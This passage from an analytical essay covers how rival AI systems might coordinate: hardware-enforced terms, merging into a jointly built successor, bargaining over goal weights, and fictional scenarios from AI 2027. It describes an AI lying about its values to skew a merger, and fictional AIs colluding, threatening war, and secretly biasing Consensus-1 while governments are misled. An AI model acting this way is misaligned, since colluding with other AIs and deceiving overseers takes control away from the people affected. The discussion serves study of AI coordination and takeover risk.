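Whoever designs or makes the chips could secretly add an exception for its own programs, and a modern chip has too many parts to inspect them all. This favours a party with influence over chipmaking. Its rival would have to either accept chips it couldn't fully check or build its own factories, which could take years.

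Terms enforced by hardware are hard to change. This helps against extortion, because a party can't loosen the restriction by threatening to leave. But it also preserves mistakes, such as a limit that turns out to block safety research. Splitting the key between the parties would let them revise the rules together, although either could then refuse a sensible change. Hardware can enforce only what it can measure. A chip can confirm that both parties signed a program, but not that the program has the same goals as its predecessor.

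### Merging the rivals' goals

Rival AI systems might not have to bind each other's successors if they shared one. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) suggested this in a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?*, which compares two ways for companies to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with not knowing what the other knows. Merging avoids some of that but brings agency costs, the losses that arise when managers serve themselves instead of the owners. AI systems might lose less by merging than companies do, because they could build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their two goals, and would have to monitor it only during its construction.

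Suppose systems A and B each score three plans for the future:

| Plan | Value to A | Value to B | Average with equal weights | Average with 70% weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Y | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Z | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The joint successor chooses plan Y, the compromise, if the weights are equal, but plan X if A has 70% of the weight, so the parties now bargain over the weights. A could also lie about its values. If it claimed that Y was worth only 2 to it, Y's average would fall to 4.5, and a successor with equal weights would choose X. Each party therefore has to verify the other's values, which is hard when the other is a large neural network.

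A party in a stronger position will demand more weight for its goals in the successor. In the numerical game, suppose A would win a race 70% of the time when both use fast methods. With q at 0.8, A expects 0.61 from racing and B expects 0.35. If the successor were equally likely to adopt A's goals or B's, each would expect 0.60. B would gain 0.25 and A would lose 0.01, so A would hold out for better terms.

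Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, points out that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a third rational one but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. This can happen when they want something they can't divide. A successor that maximises a weighted average of their utilities will give it to whichever side has more weight, which the other side won't accept. Both might accept a fair coin toss, but a standard maximiser never strictly prefers a toss to both of its possible results. The rivals could avoid the problem by tossing the coin before they build the successor, as long as the loser couldn't back out.

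Different beliefs cause another difficulty. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* explains that a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports fixed weights when the parties agree on how likely each outcome is. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that fixed weights are inappropriate when they disagree. The better arrangement shifts weight towards the party whose predictions come true. If A thinks an event is 80% likely and B thinks it is 20% likely, equal weights become 80 to 20 in A's favour if the event happens and 80 to 20 in B's favour if it doesn't. Each party expects an average weight of 68% by its own beliefs, so both prefer this to fixed equal weights.

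After the event, the loser will want to renegotiate. It can't if the original systems shut down once the successor takes over, which makes the merger binding. But if the originals keep copies of themselves in case the successor turns out to be biased, the copies could restart the race.

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* says AIs will probably coordinate much more easily than people, for instance by merging in this way. But current networks have no explicit list of values to average. Two such systems could still train a successor on an agreed compromise, but they would face the usual difficulty of getting a trained system to pursue the intended goals. A merger also doesn't prevent drift, because the joint successor may keep improving itself. With no rival, though, it can take as long as it needs over each change.

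### Joint successors in fiction

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine a joint successor called Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that they describe as partly guesswork. The AI Futures Project's later scenario with Elara-3 and Agent-4 reuses the idea and describes two kinds of merger.

The first combines two systems without giving them a new goal. After Chinese hackers steal Agent-4, the Chinese system Deep-1 joins forces with it in something like a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both work together throughout the Chinese company's research. Neither can seize power alone, so neither gains by cheating. Such an arrangement would last only until one side no longer needed the other, which further self-improvement could bring about.

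Later, Agent-4 and Deep-2, the improved version of Deep-1, threaten war with conventional and biological weapons. They negotiate with Elara-3, which is loyal to its American developers, and all three design Consensus-1 to enforce a settlement. Deep-2 gets half of the resources in space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war, but they know how much Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. They therefore get more than their strength alone would justify, as a party can when its rival has more to lose if talks fail.

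Consensus-1 is secretly biased against people outside the negotiation. Most governments believe that Consensus-1 will enforce an arms control treaty, and only top American officials know that it will also divide up space. Governments that can't examine the design have to rely on advice from the AIs that wrote it.

The deal could collapse at any time in the months before Consensus-1 takes over, so its designers keep their weapons ready. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and no single party could easily force it to change the terms, even after discovering that another had cheated in the design.
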